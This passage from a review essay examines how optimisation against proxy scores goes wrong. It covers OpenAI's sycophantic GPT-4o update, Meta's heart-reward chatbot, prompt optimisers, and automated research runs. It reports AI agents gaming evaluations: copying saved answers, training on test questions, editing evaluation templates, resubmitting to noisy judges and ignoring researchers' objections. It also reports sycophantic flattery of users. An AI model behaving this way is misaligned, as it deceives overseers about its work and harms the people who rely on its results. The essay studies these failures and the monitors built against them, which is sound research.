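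Jiang and colleagues found the problem by checking finished designs from five systems on a separate set of buildings. Depending on the system, between 43% and 72% of the structurally sound designs broke the rule, and their own system was the worst. They then enforced the rule inside the loop and repeated the main experiment with one language model.

| | Rule not enforced | Rule enforced |
|---|---|---|
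| Designs that passed the structural checks | 91.3% | 61.5% |
| Designs that also passed held-out wind and earthquake tests and the beam rule | 35.6% | 45.4% |
| Concrete used | 5,610 m³ | 5,032 m³ |

After the change, fewer designs passed the structural checks, but the share that passed everything went up. Many of the lost passes were designs that had succeeded by breaking the rule, so anyone who looked only at the structural checks would have wrongly concluded that the change had ruined the system. More than half of the designs still failed at least one check, and the held-out tests use the same physical model as the loop, so they can't reveal errors in that model.

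### How far the analogy holds

These engineers had physical theory to work with. Once Drela had seen the bump, he could use the theory of airflow to explain why drag rose on either side of it, and a program to calculate the drag at any other lift. No comparable theory exists for the furniture shop's chatbot. Someone reading its conversations would see that handovers had stopped, but couldn't calculate which other kinds of conversation the same rewrite had made worse.

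Theory helped less with prediction than this contrast suggests. Drela thought that even the most experienced aerodynamicist could not have foreseen the six bumps, and concluded that writing an adequate criterion at the outset requires long experience of closely related problems. Shells collapsed in tests before Koiter explained why, and the simulated submarine surfaced before Doyle's proof. Engineers do try to list failures beforehand, using failure mode and effects analysis, but in most of these cases they discovered the important failure by examining what the optimisation had produced. This supports the weak claim and counts against the strong claim's requirement for a full account before the search starts.

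The warnings from these cases apply to customer conversations better than the remedies do. Drela's test conditions differ in a single number, so six of them can cover the range from 1.0 to 1.5 fairly evenly, and a designer can check the gaps between them. This doesn't work for customers' messages, which differ in many ways. Robust control needs a precise description of everything that may vary, and nobody can write one for every message a customer might send. A team can still add more varied conversations to its evaluation, but it has no guarantee about how the system will behave in the ones it left out.

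Building design also has the advantage of codes, which record much of what earlier engineers learned from failures. The beam rule was already published, so someone only had to add it to the loop. A team with a new chatbot has no comparable rulebook and must write most of its own rules.

Evolved circuits are probably the closest match to language-model systems. Bird and Layzell admit that it has been difficult to establish exactly how their evolved oscillators work, and a simulation that included the expected stray electrical effects did not reproduce the circuits' behaviour. They still found serious faults by changing the temperature, swapping parts and looking at the output, but without a theory of how the circuits worked, they could not show that no other faults remained.

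## Reports from products and production systems

Companies that run AI products sometimes publish accounts of a search that went wrong. These accounts can show that a failure happens outside the laboratory and how it came about, but not how often it happens, because companies have little reason to write up updates that caused no trouble. Two detailed accounts concern a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users and a set of tools for reviewing contracts and code.

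### An update that users liked in tests

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them when it shouldn't. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions among the effects. One user jokingly proposed opening a cafe that would serve soggy cereal, and ChatGPT answered that the plan "has potential". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report this exchange in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

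OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) found that account "relatively thin" and compared the fuller post of 2 May to a good postmortem on a service outage.

According to the fuller account, OpenAI trains each version by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a blunter diagnosis from inside the company, that the training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. OpenAI's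 posts describe no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it is uncertain how much the thumbs signal contributed.

The update did well in testing. Offline evaluations, which run a model on stored prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and "generally looked good". OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their behaviour with that of other users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers had made many candidates and picked the handful with the highest intelligence and safety scores to test on users. The winner was a version that staff called HH. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

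The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because it measured much the same thing. OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, it raises the score both in training and in the test. Picking the most popular of several candidates then selects for flattery again.

OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before release, reported that HH's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The two sources disagree about how clearly anyone had identified the fault. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to its good numbers than to this unquantified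 misgiving and released HH, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

### A failure with a name but no test

By its own account, OpenAI knew about this kind of failure. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI's researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, but no evaluation in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly dealt with harm by malicious users, and the company used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a launch.

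The episode therefore doesn't fit the simplest version of the argument, in which a search goes wrong because nobody has studied how the system fails. An evaluation may omit a failure that the people who designed it already know about. OpenAI could name the failure, but it had no account of how often HH flattered people or how much harm that did. Managers can easily overrule a comment that a model seems "slightly off". If a tester had instead reported that HH endorsed a bad plan in 30 of 100 test conversations and the previous version in 10, they could have weighed those figures against the A/B test.

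OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. That version dated from late March, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count it among the updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described as "too sycophant-y and annoying". It was also better at mathematics, science and coding, and the company didn't want to lose those gains. So the rollback undid the latest increase in sycophancy but not the earlier one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's investigation also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was available for only a few days, so most of these cases probably involved other versions.

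Afterwards OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour or personality problems, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It planned an early testing phase for volunteers and said it would give hands-on testing more weight in final decisions. In its first post, the company had promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

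### What people approve of and what helps them

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta later measured a similar trade-off in a live product, in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). Users of the company's chatbot can put a heart on a reply, and do so for about one reply in 1,000. The team trained a reward model to predict these hearts. They then trained three versions of a language model with different weights on the predicted hearts, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety the same. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

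| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from a second reward model, so it is also a proxy. At the higher weight, the gain in hearts is about 280 per million replies. At the lower weight, the gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.

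People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight started saying goodbye to people who hadn't finished, sometimes in every turn. This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law, since a farewell accompanies satisfaction but doesn't cause it. Before this training, the reward model's predictions had correlated at 0.95 with changes in actual hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. The predictions stayed roughly right afterwards, because hearts did go up. The specification gap was between hearts and helpfulness, which Han and colleagues could see because they were already measuring both. They judged that the version with the lower weight struck a healthy balance.

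Randomised experiments show more directly why approval is a poor guide to benefit. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those with the sycophantic one rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its responses as better and trusted it more. Two further experiments used imagined conflicts and found larger effects in the same direction. Participants stated these intentions straight after one conversation and may not have acted on them.

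Some harms may appear later and be too small to trace to a particular reply. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people who had used a sycophantic chatbot reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. People still tended to pick the sycophantic chatbot when given a choice, and a thumbs-up button records that preference without capturing the later drop in satisfaction.

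Data from a whole product can show how often a problem occurs, unlike accounts of single incidents. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) ran an automated classifier on 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up.

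Ratings differed when the harm had apparently already happened. Users who had acted on the chatbot's words or adopted its value judgements often expressed regret, and their conversations got fewer thumbs-up than average. Users who had apparently come to believe something false still rated their conversations above average. User feedback can therefore penalise harms that people notice but may reward those they don't. The comparison can't show how the same people would have rated a different reply.

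Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. Its scores avoided most of the bias in raw user ratings, but selecting the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses didn't substantially change the rate of harmful responses.

User feedback is probably not the main reason that chatbots are sycophantic in general. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three families of open models at each stage of their training. Most of the sycophancy was present before the models were trained on people's preferences, and that stage increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined public preference datasets and found that preferred responses were only somewhat more validating, often in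 cases where agreement was appropriate. But these results don't rule out OpenAI's explanation, because it concerned a sudden increase in sycophancy in a model that OpenAI had already trained, after it added live feedback from its own users.

### Prompt optimisers for contracts and code

Wahi (2026), who also wrote the theoretical comparison of search methods, describes several months of running prompt optimisers in production in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*. The work used ten test suites of 9 to 100 cases each, nine on contracts and compliance and one on software quality. Some loops rewrote the prompt of an agent that reviewed documents, and others rewrote the prompt of an LLM judge to bring its ratings of code closer to reference ratings.

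The judge loop produced a striking failure in an early prototype. The judge rated software on a scale from 1 to 5, and the score was the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between its ratings and those of human experts. The failure took five steps:

1. The optimiser proposed a prompt in which a placeholder replaced the entire scoring rubric.
2. Without a rubric, the judge returned ordinary prose that contained none of the expected ratings.
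3. The program that extracted the ratings hit an error and, without reporting it, recorded a 3 for every quality.
4. The human ratings were closer to 3 on average than the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the measured error improved from 0.96 to 0.92.
5. Because the error had fallen, the selection step promoted the empty prompt as the winner.

An invented example shows how this can happen. If experts rate four programs 2, 3, 3 and 4, a judge that rates each one a point too high ranks them correctly but has a mean error of 1. A judge that always answers 3 has a mean error of only 0.5, though its ratings don't show which programs are better. Nobody had considered this specification gap in the mean error, and a default value in the program's error handling let the search reach it. Wahi writes that only a human audit caught the problem, but contradicts this by also listing it among the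 incidents that the automatic checks stopped.

The keyword case, in which the pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0% but defect detection did not improve, came from the other kind of loop. A judge compared each of the agent's explanations with a human reviewer's. The judge favoured certain standard terms, so the optimiser made the agent open every explanation with a stock paragraph full of them. The compliance suites, which score explanations this way, have at most 19 cases each, and no single number of cases up to 19 gives both percentages. Unless Wahi pooled several suites, the two rates come from different sets of cases, for example 3 of 13 and 12 of 15. The increase is still large, but it may be based on about a dozen cases.

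Wrong reference answers did more damage. A program that converted reviewers' comments into labels marked a clause as acceptable whenever it didn't find a particular piece of text. One agreement got this label when it should have failed for lacking mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and marked the report as a false alarm. The optimiser then treated the correct behaviour as a fault and deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. The bad label would have made one result wrong in a one-off evaluation, but in the loop it led the optimiser to remove an ability that the agent already had.

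The agents could also cheat without help from the optimiser. In early runs they could read files, and they copied expected answers from the results of previous evaluations saved in their workspace. On a suite of 47 contract cases, one agent scored 100%, but it scored 68.1% (32 cases) after the saved results and file tools were removed. Five other suites showed the same pattern, with scores as low as 35.3% after the removal. The comparison may slightly exaggerate the cheating, because removing the tools can itself cause failures. In one baseline, four cases timed out because the agent kept trying to open files.

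One badly written case exposed the copying. Its reference answer treated a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation of the rules, so an agent that didn't copy could pass at most 46 of the 47 cases.

Wahi sorts these and other failures into four classes by where the error enters. (The paper counts eleven failures, but its list has twelve entries.)

| Class | Where the error enters | Example |
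|---|---|---|
| Judge bias | The judge's assessment | A service that would run out of memory gets 4 out of 5 for robustness, but a human expert gives it 1 |
| Harness and metric failures | The code and formulas around the judge | A correct quotation fails because it leaves out standard wording |
| Ground-truth errors | The reference answers | A clause that breaks the rules has the label "acceptable" |
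| Reward hacking | The response of the agent or optimiser to the score | An agent copies saved answers |

Most of these errors are in the evaluation, not the agent. Someone who studied only the agent's outputs might have caught the stock paragraph, but finding the bad label would have required comparing the outputs with the reference answers and the reviewers' original comments. A team that wants to use an optimiser should therefore document failures in the scoring as well as in the system.

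### Six attempts to repair a judge

Giving a judge descriptions of its failures did not fix them. Wahi tried six times to bring the code-quality judge's ratings closer to the reference ratings for 54 repositories. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches (of 54) | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (original rubric) | 25 | 0.67 |
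| 2 | Stricter definitions to counter leniency | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Caps on scores for memory leaks in server code | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Steps for checking its reasoning | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Caps on scores for a similar leak in user interfaces | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons first, then the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Rounds 2, 3 and 5 each addressed a fault that Wahi knew about, but none increased the number of exact matches. This is slight evidence that a good account of failures is not enough, since the team also has to use it to make a change that affects the score. In round 6 the rubric stayed the same, but the judge had to write its reasons before giving a number. Wahi's explanation is that a model that gives the number first then produces reasons to justify it.

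Wahi reports that changing the order of the output gained 9.3 percentage points, or five repositories, over round 5. Nothing else changed between the two rounds, so this is the fair comparison for the effect of the order, but round 5 was also the worst of the six. The whole campaign gained three repositories over the original judge. Repeating an unchanged test typically moved the result by at most one case, so the gain may be real, and the fall in mean error supports this.

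The reference ratings are a bigger weakness. Senior engineers rated only 15 of the repositories. A model that Wahi's team had tuned to match those ratings labelled the other 39, so most of the table measures agreement with another model. The calibration also shows how misleading a small sample can be. One prompt reached 80% exact agreement on the 15 repositories used for tuning but only 51.9% (the round 6 figure) on all 54.

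### Wahi's safeguards

The system that Wahi eventually built, called PROCTOR, divides the work so that no component can both propose a change and apply it. One model diagnoses failures, a second drafts an edit to the prompt, and a third, the Teacher, reviews the draft. None of them can open files or run anything. A coordinating agent runs the tests and applies the edits. Five sets of safeguards surround this arrangement:

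- The agent under test runs in a clean workspace without saved answers or access to files.
- The three models start afresh in each round and receive only the information that the coordinator sends them.
- Fixed rules reject a draft that adds more than one example, normally more than two edits, an instruction to read files or run commands, or a change to the required output format. The Teacher can't overrule them.
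- In suites of at least 20 cases, some cases stay hidden from the models that write and review the edits. The coordinator reads only the overall pass rate on these cases.
- Each suite contains a canary, a deliberately impossible case modelled on the accidental one. If an agent passes it, the team looks for a leak before trusting any result.

After applying an edit, the coordinator runs the tests again and keeps the edit only if the pass rate has not fallen.

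These rules would stop some of the failures more reliably than others. The clean workspace removes the saved answers, and an impossible canary case can expose a leak that nobody had thought of, unless the agent cheats selectively and fails that case. The hidden cases offer little protection against the stock paragraph if the same judge marks them, because the terms it favours will raise the score there too. The rule about pass rates would even have favoured deleting the tax rules, because the wrong label raised the agent's score. Only a reviewer who recognised the tax rules as correct could have objected, and the Teacher is another language model that might not have done so.

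The Teacher's record is mixed. Over roughly 50 rounds of optimisation, the automatic checks rejected or reversed edits 13 times. In six cases the Teacher had approved an edit that then lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%. On the largest suite, a run finished without a rejection or reversal. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 hidden ones, which Wahi considers the only result in the work that supports a claim of generalisation. That support is weak, because the gain on the hidden cases amounts to only two more passes.

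### One author's loops

Wahi is the sole author, used models from a single family and ran each test once. Most suites had fewer than 20 cases. Outsiders can't check the numbers because Wahi can't release the system. The paper acknowledges all these limitations, and also that models produced the labels.

*What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) provides some independent support for the general pattern. It describes 123 rounds in which an AI agent tried to develop new skills for robots. It, too, attributes what the loop learned mainly to the evaluators, acceptance checks and stored memory, and less to the agent that proposed changes. The loop exploited errors in the evaluator. It also kept testing each task from the same four starting conditions in a simulator that never varied, so after a while the results provided no new information.

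Neither source gives a usable failure rate. Wahi reports 13 interventions in about 50 rounds, but two of them may have been false alarms, because the instructions to the optimiser allowed three examples per edit while the automatic check allowed one. The count also leaves out any failures the checks missed. For example, a wrong label that raises the pass rate would pass all five safeguards and be recorded as an improvement.

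## Observations of automated research runs

Wahi's optimisers edited only prompts, but in autoresearch loops like Prolific's, an AI agent can change program code, training data or a scientific model. A person gives the agent a working system, a score to improve, a budget and some rules. The agent uses the results of earlier experiments to choose each new one. When the budget runs out, or the agent decides it has finished, it returns the version with the best score.

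Automated research runs are a demanding test of a proxy evaluation because the search tries many candidates and people read very few of them. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents ran about 10,000 experiments in two weeks. Reviewing each experiment for five minutes would take one person about five months of full-time work, so in practice nearly every experiment is judged by a single number.

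Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, calls the evaluator the component most exposed to gaming. Akhbari splits the common complaint that research agents lack "taste" into two faults. An agent may propose too few new ideas, or its evaluator may score ideas badly. Prolific's loop had the first fault and never tried its most promising idea. A wildfire project had the second, because the agent found plausible candidates but the score could not rank them.

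### Two wildfire formulas with almost the same score

In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) had an agent improve the fire component of an ecosystem model, which predicts how much land burns around the world. The model predicted too much fire in several regions that rarely burn. Adding a term that lowers predicted fire was an easy way to raise the overall score, but such a term can worsen the predictions for places that do burn, such as boreal forests. The rules barred the agent from writing separate formulas for named regions.

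In the clearest run, the agent produced two serious candidates of the same type, one tuned more aggressively than the other.

| Candidate | Global score | Change in boreal score | Outside reviewer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| More aggressive | 0.6774 | −0.086 | Reject |
| Gentler | 0.6767 | −0.004 | Accept |

The global score averages over all regions, so small leads in many regions can outweigh a collapse in the boreal forests. Suppose, for illustration, it were a plain average of 14 regions, two of them boreal. Trailing by 0.082 in both boreal regions would put the aggressive formula about 0.012 behind on the average. To finish 0.0007 ahead, it would need to lead by only about 0.0145 in each of the other twelve, and leads of that size would hardly attract attention.

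Srinivasan and Paragiri write that the global score favoured the worse formula. They also say that the gap of 0.0007 is within the noise, so it seems more accurate to say that the score didn't distinguish the two formulas. A selector that used only the score would still have chosen the aggressive one.

A separate program monitored the run and sent a summary of the evidence to an outside reviewer whenever the agent reached a decision. The reviewer was another copy of the agent's language model, GPT-5.5. It rejected the top-scoring candidate because of the regional results, and the gentler formula was accepted instead. In a different run, the reviewer refused to let the agent stop and made it try combinations it had skipped, but the original model was still kept at the end.

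Srinivasan and Paragiri understood the boreal problem before the search, and the agent's instructions already required regional checks. An agent with those instructions but no reviewer still produced a formula that worsened results in the boreal regions. The case resembles OpenAI's trouble with sycophancy, where people knew about the failure but the release decision didn't depend on it.

Most of the evidence comes from one run, which Srinivasan and Paragiri present as a single clean instance. They leave open how often a reviewer would change the outcome, and one of their strongest candidates came from a run without a reviewer.

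### Real and brittle gains in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy, on fixed hardware, in as little time as possible. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI agents, reported in July on six models that each tried to speed up a recent record, with budgets of up to $10,000.

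Training times vary even when the code doesn't change, so a search that keeps the fastest result tends to overestimate the speedup (the optimiser's curse). GPT-5.5 alone produced about 650 variants, which gave it many chances to record a fast time by luck. METR told the agents to confirm promising changes with eight runs, and afterwards re-ran every claimed improvement more than 40 times. In those re-runs, the gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, while Claude Opus 4.8 kept a speedup of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 kept about 1%.

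Re-running can confirm a gain but can't show whether it is worth having, so METR asked the speedrun's maintainer to review the ten main changes by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The maintainer would have accepted seven, four of them with the reservation that they were less general, and would have rejected two as brittle and one because it had no effect. The acceptable changes accounted for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's confirmed speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

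One of the brittle changes froze part of the model once its error came within about 0.001 of the target. This saves time, but it is tuned so closely to one target that it would be little use elsewhere. The maintainer's favourite change was GPT-5.5's overhaul of how the program loads data, which the agent arrived at by timing each step. In the agent's own timings, the freezing trick gained 0.5% and the data loader 0.4%, so the change the maintainer would have thrown out scored slightly higher. METR regards the brittle changes as a special case of reward hacking. The maintainer was more lenient and thought some of the underlying techniques quite reasonable, but described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

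METR also had to fix its own evaluation after agents tried to cheat on early versions of the task. It moved the timer and the accuracy check into files the agents could not edit. It set aside a batch of runs from an older starting point because the models seemed to be reproducing later human records from memory.

Newer agents do better at the speedrun than METR's results suggest. On a track that counts training steps instead of time, Prime Intellect's agents reached the target in 2,930 steps, against a human baseline of 2,990. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, which covers 153 runs with 18 models, lists a validated result of 2,726 steps for Claude Fable 5. Automated search clearly succeeded on this well-defined score, but the results don't show how many of the changes a maintainer would want to use in other models.

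### Agents that resubmitted the same work

In 2026 Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, ran a series of research projects with teams of four to six Claude agents. A typical run lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions. A hidden test scored each submission, and the scores appeared on a leaderboard that all the agents could read. The agents could use these scores to choose what to submit next, so the test was not a held-out check even though it was hidden.

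One project asked the agents to collect evidence that Claude was shaping the opinions of AI safety researchers and to present it in a blog post, which an LLM judge scored. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had worked out that the judge's scores were noisy, so they kept resubmitting the same text hoping to get a higher score by chance, which works well on a leaderboard that keeps the best score.

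Arcadia's researchers intervened to ask for good science, but the agents kept following the original prompt, which had told them to maximise the score. A second run with a different Claude model, more time and no interventions produced the same behaviour. Arcadia acknowledges that fixing the project's conclusion in advance may have encouraged this.

People often misjudged these runs from the outside. In a project on teaching a model artificial concepts, the score rose steadily and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. The team then copied the agents' conversations partway through and asked the copied agents what they were working on. One agent had abandoned its own experiment to copy a competitor, another was optimising directly against the hidden test, and a third had made more than ten near-duplicate submissions in a row to benefit from noise in the score. None of this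 seemed to spoil the overall result.

The researcher on the blog-post project made the opposite mistake and dismissed the second run entirely. Asking the agents the same questions revealed stretches of real research, including one agent that began to gather new data after a restart had cleared its memory. That agent went back to optimising its score as soon as it lost first place. An agent can answer such questions falsely, so the record of its submissions is better evidence than its account of them.

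In Arcadia's most successful run, the agents had to change a model in a way that would survive later training. The score stopped being useful almost immediately because their early submissions already reached the top of the scale. The agents then built harder tests of their own and used them to improve their methods until they found one that worked. A repeat with one fewer agent went much the same way.

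Arcadia thinks the agents could pursue the purpose of the task because they could no longer raise their score. That may be right, but nobody ran the same task with a score that could still rise. A harder test was also easy to devise, since the agents only had to make the later training more severe. There is no equally obvious way to make a test of a blog post harder. Still, the run counts against the strong claim, because the agents themselves noticed that the evaluation was inadequate and improved it. Their work was difficult to check because their descriptions of it became harder to understand as the run went on.

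### The audits of PostTrainBench

Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, gave each agent ten hours and one graphics processor to train a small language model for a particular benchmark. The agents could use almost any method, but they were not allowed to train on the test questions, alter the evaluation or submit a different model. In early trials, some agents altered the evaluation or downloaded a finished model. Rank and colleagues rewrote the instructions and added an LLM judge to inspect each run's code and data. Any run the judge flags now receives the untrained model's score.

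When Rank and colleagues added more agents to the leaderboard, the judge raised 23 flags for training on test material, across five agents. Most agents had acknowledged the rule against this early in their runs. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest overall score, received 12 of the flags in 84 runs. The researchers conclude that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, but the data support this only weakly. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with no flags, and Opus 4.6 had three times as many runs as weaker agents such as Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, which also received flags.

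The team corrected the leaderboard again in March 2026. According to the changelog on the *PostTrainBench* website, they repeated the affected runs of five models because agents had edited the template that formats messages to the trained model. Rank and colleagues had deliberately kept the format constant so that only gains from training would count, though an agent might edit the template simply to get a badly formatted model working.

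This score depends heavily on formatting. The untrained models average 7.5%, largely because they give answers in the wrong form, and showing them a few worked examples raises the average to 18.1% without any training. Opus 4.6 reached 23.2%, and *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9% for the best agent in its ICML abstract. An agent can therefore get much of the available gain legitimately by teaching a model to format its answers correctly.

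An independent check suggests that the audits are repeatable. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) used a language model to look for reward hacking in the records of 90 PostTrainBench runs, without showing it the auditors' rulings. The model flagged 10 of the 11 runs in which the auditors had found cheating. It missed the other because the script that prepared the training data was not in that run's record.

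### Deliberate gaming and honest mis-selection

A standard of evidence for intent is needed to distinguish an agent that games the score by disguising copied test questions from one that searches honestly but chooses badly, such as by picking the aggressive wildfire formula because it has the higher number. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, counts an exploit attempt only if the agent acts on it and its commands show the purpose. It doesn't require a stated motive, because some models reveal much more of their reasoning than others. A person checks every finding, and ambiguous cases are listed separately.

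Breaking a rule turns out to be a poor guide to intent.

| What the agent did | Broke a rule? | Evidence of a purpose to game the score |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed a wildfire formula that damaged boreal predictions | No | None |
| Kept speedups that were only lucky timings | No | None |
| Trained on test questions that a public data set had labelled as training data | Yes | Little, since the label was misleading |
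| Used a forbidden service hours after acknowledging the ban | Yes | Unclear, since the ban had probably dropped out of its working memory |
| Resubmitted the same post to a noisy judge | No | Strong |
| Copied test questions and renamed parts to hide it | Yes | Strong |

An account of failures helps most when a team has chosen the wrong formula in good faith. Once someone has recorded that fire suppression makes boreal predictions worse, the team can include the boreal score in its decision, and researchers searching in good faith will look for formulas that do well on it. Measurement noise is just as easy to address, by repeating the measurement.

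Knowing how the system fails helps much less against gaming. A complete list of a small model's mistakes in mathematics would not reveal that an agent had trained it on the answers. The team needs to know how agents exploit the evaluation, and it can learn this only by reading the records of runs, since the final score and often the finished product look fine. It may also have to keep updating that knowledge. PostTrainBench dealt with the cheating already seen and then found other forms of it, but these came mostly from newly added agents, so they don't prove that any agent adapted to the new checks.

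Describing the failure to the agent doesn't reliably prevent it either. Arcadia's agents carried on after their researchers objected, and PostTrainBench's agents broke a rule that many of them had restated in their own words. Limits on what an agent can access, such as METR's protected timer, don't depend on the agent's cooperation.

### The selection of striking cases

Accounts of research runs, like companies' reports on their products, can't show how often searches go wrong, because people write about the runs that surprise them. Srinivasan and Paragiri chose the run in which the effect was clearest, and Arcadia chose three projects as illustrations. If one run in 100 goes wrong in an interesting way, a group that has done 300 runs will have about three to write about, and a reader who sees only those accounts can't tell that the other 297 were unremarkable.

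Successes are also reported selectively. In an April note on the speedrun, METR (2026) counted 77 records, four of them credited to an AI agent alongside a person. One of those agents found that the compiled code was ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. But the official history lists only ideas that worked, so nobody can say how many failed attempts came before these four, or how much the human partners contributed.

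PostTrainBench's figures are more useful because they include the runs in which no cheating was detected. Opus 4.6 received 12 flags in 84 runs (14%), and *Open-Endedness Bench* found cheating in 11 of the 90 runs it examined (12%). Both figures are rates of detected cheating in a contest where agents could access the test questions, so they don't measure how often searches make a product worse. They may also be too low, because some agents labelled the copied material in code comments, and a judge is more likely to miss copying that isn't labelled. However, Rank and colleagues warn that their judge may sometimes flag a run that didn't cheat.

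METR's six long runs are a small sample, but METR reported all of them. Four produced real speedups, though part of what the best two agents found was too brittle to keep. The other two runs produced no real gain.

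## Evidence on whether a person must supply the account of failures

The strong claim is that a person must describe a system's failures before an automated search begins. Two cases count against it. Arcadia's agents built harder tests when the original score stopped being useful, and Husain's trial of Anthropic's evaluation tool also counts as contrary evidence, but each is a single case. A better test would be a large search that ran with almost no human help and clearly recorded what people had decided beforehand. Anthropic published such a study in August 2026.

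### Ten failures and 1,601 methods

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), teams of AI agents trained small open language models to avoid ten specific failures. These were sycophancy, deception, hallucination, power seeking, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking, concealing uncertainty, giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) and obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output (prompt injection). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours.

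Before each run, four other agents reviewed the published research. Each of the five agents then repeatedly picked a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and sent its code to a monitoring model. The monitor rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. Each approved method had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor to train the target model. A separate program then scored the trained model and posted the result for the other agents.

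Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each one, the program calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

*c* = (score − baseline)/(1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the untrained model's score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third has an ordinary average of 42% but a geometric mean of only 26%. If any benchmark stays at or below its baseline, the whole score is zero, so an agent gains little by exploiting a flaw in just one of them.

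Chen and colleagues also used three checks outside the score. A capability check disqualified any method that clearly damaged general ability. A benchmark hidden from the agents tested the same failure on different material. The third check used Petri, an open-source auditing tool in which one model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test, and a judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10.

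The top method on each leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. Under Petri, the selected methods did better than no training for almost every failure and conversation length, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The searches therefore improved behaviour as well as scores. A second monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported was among the 39.

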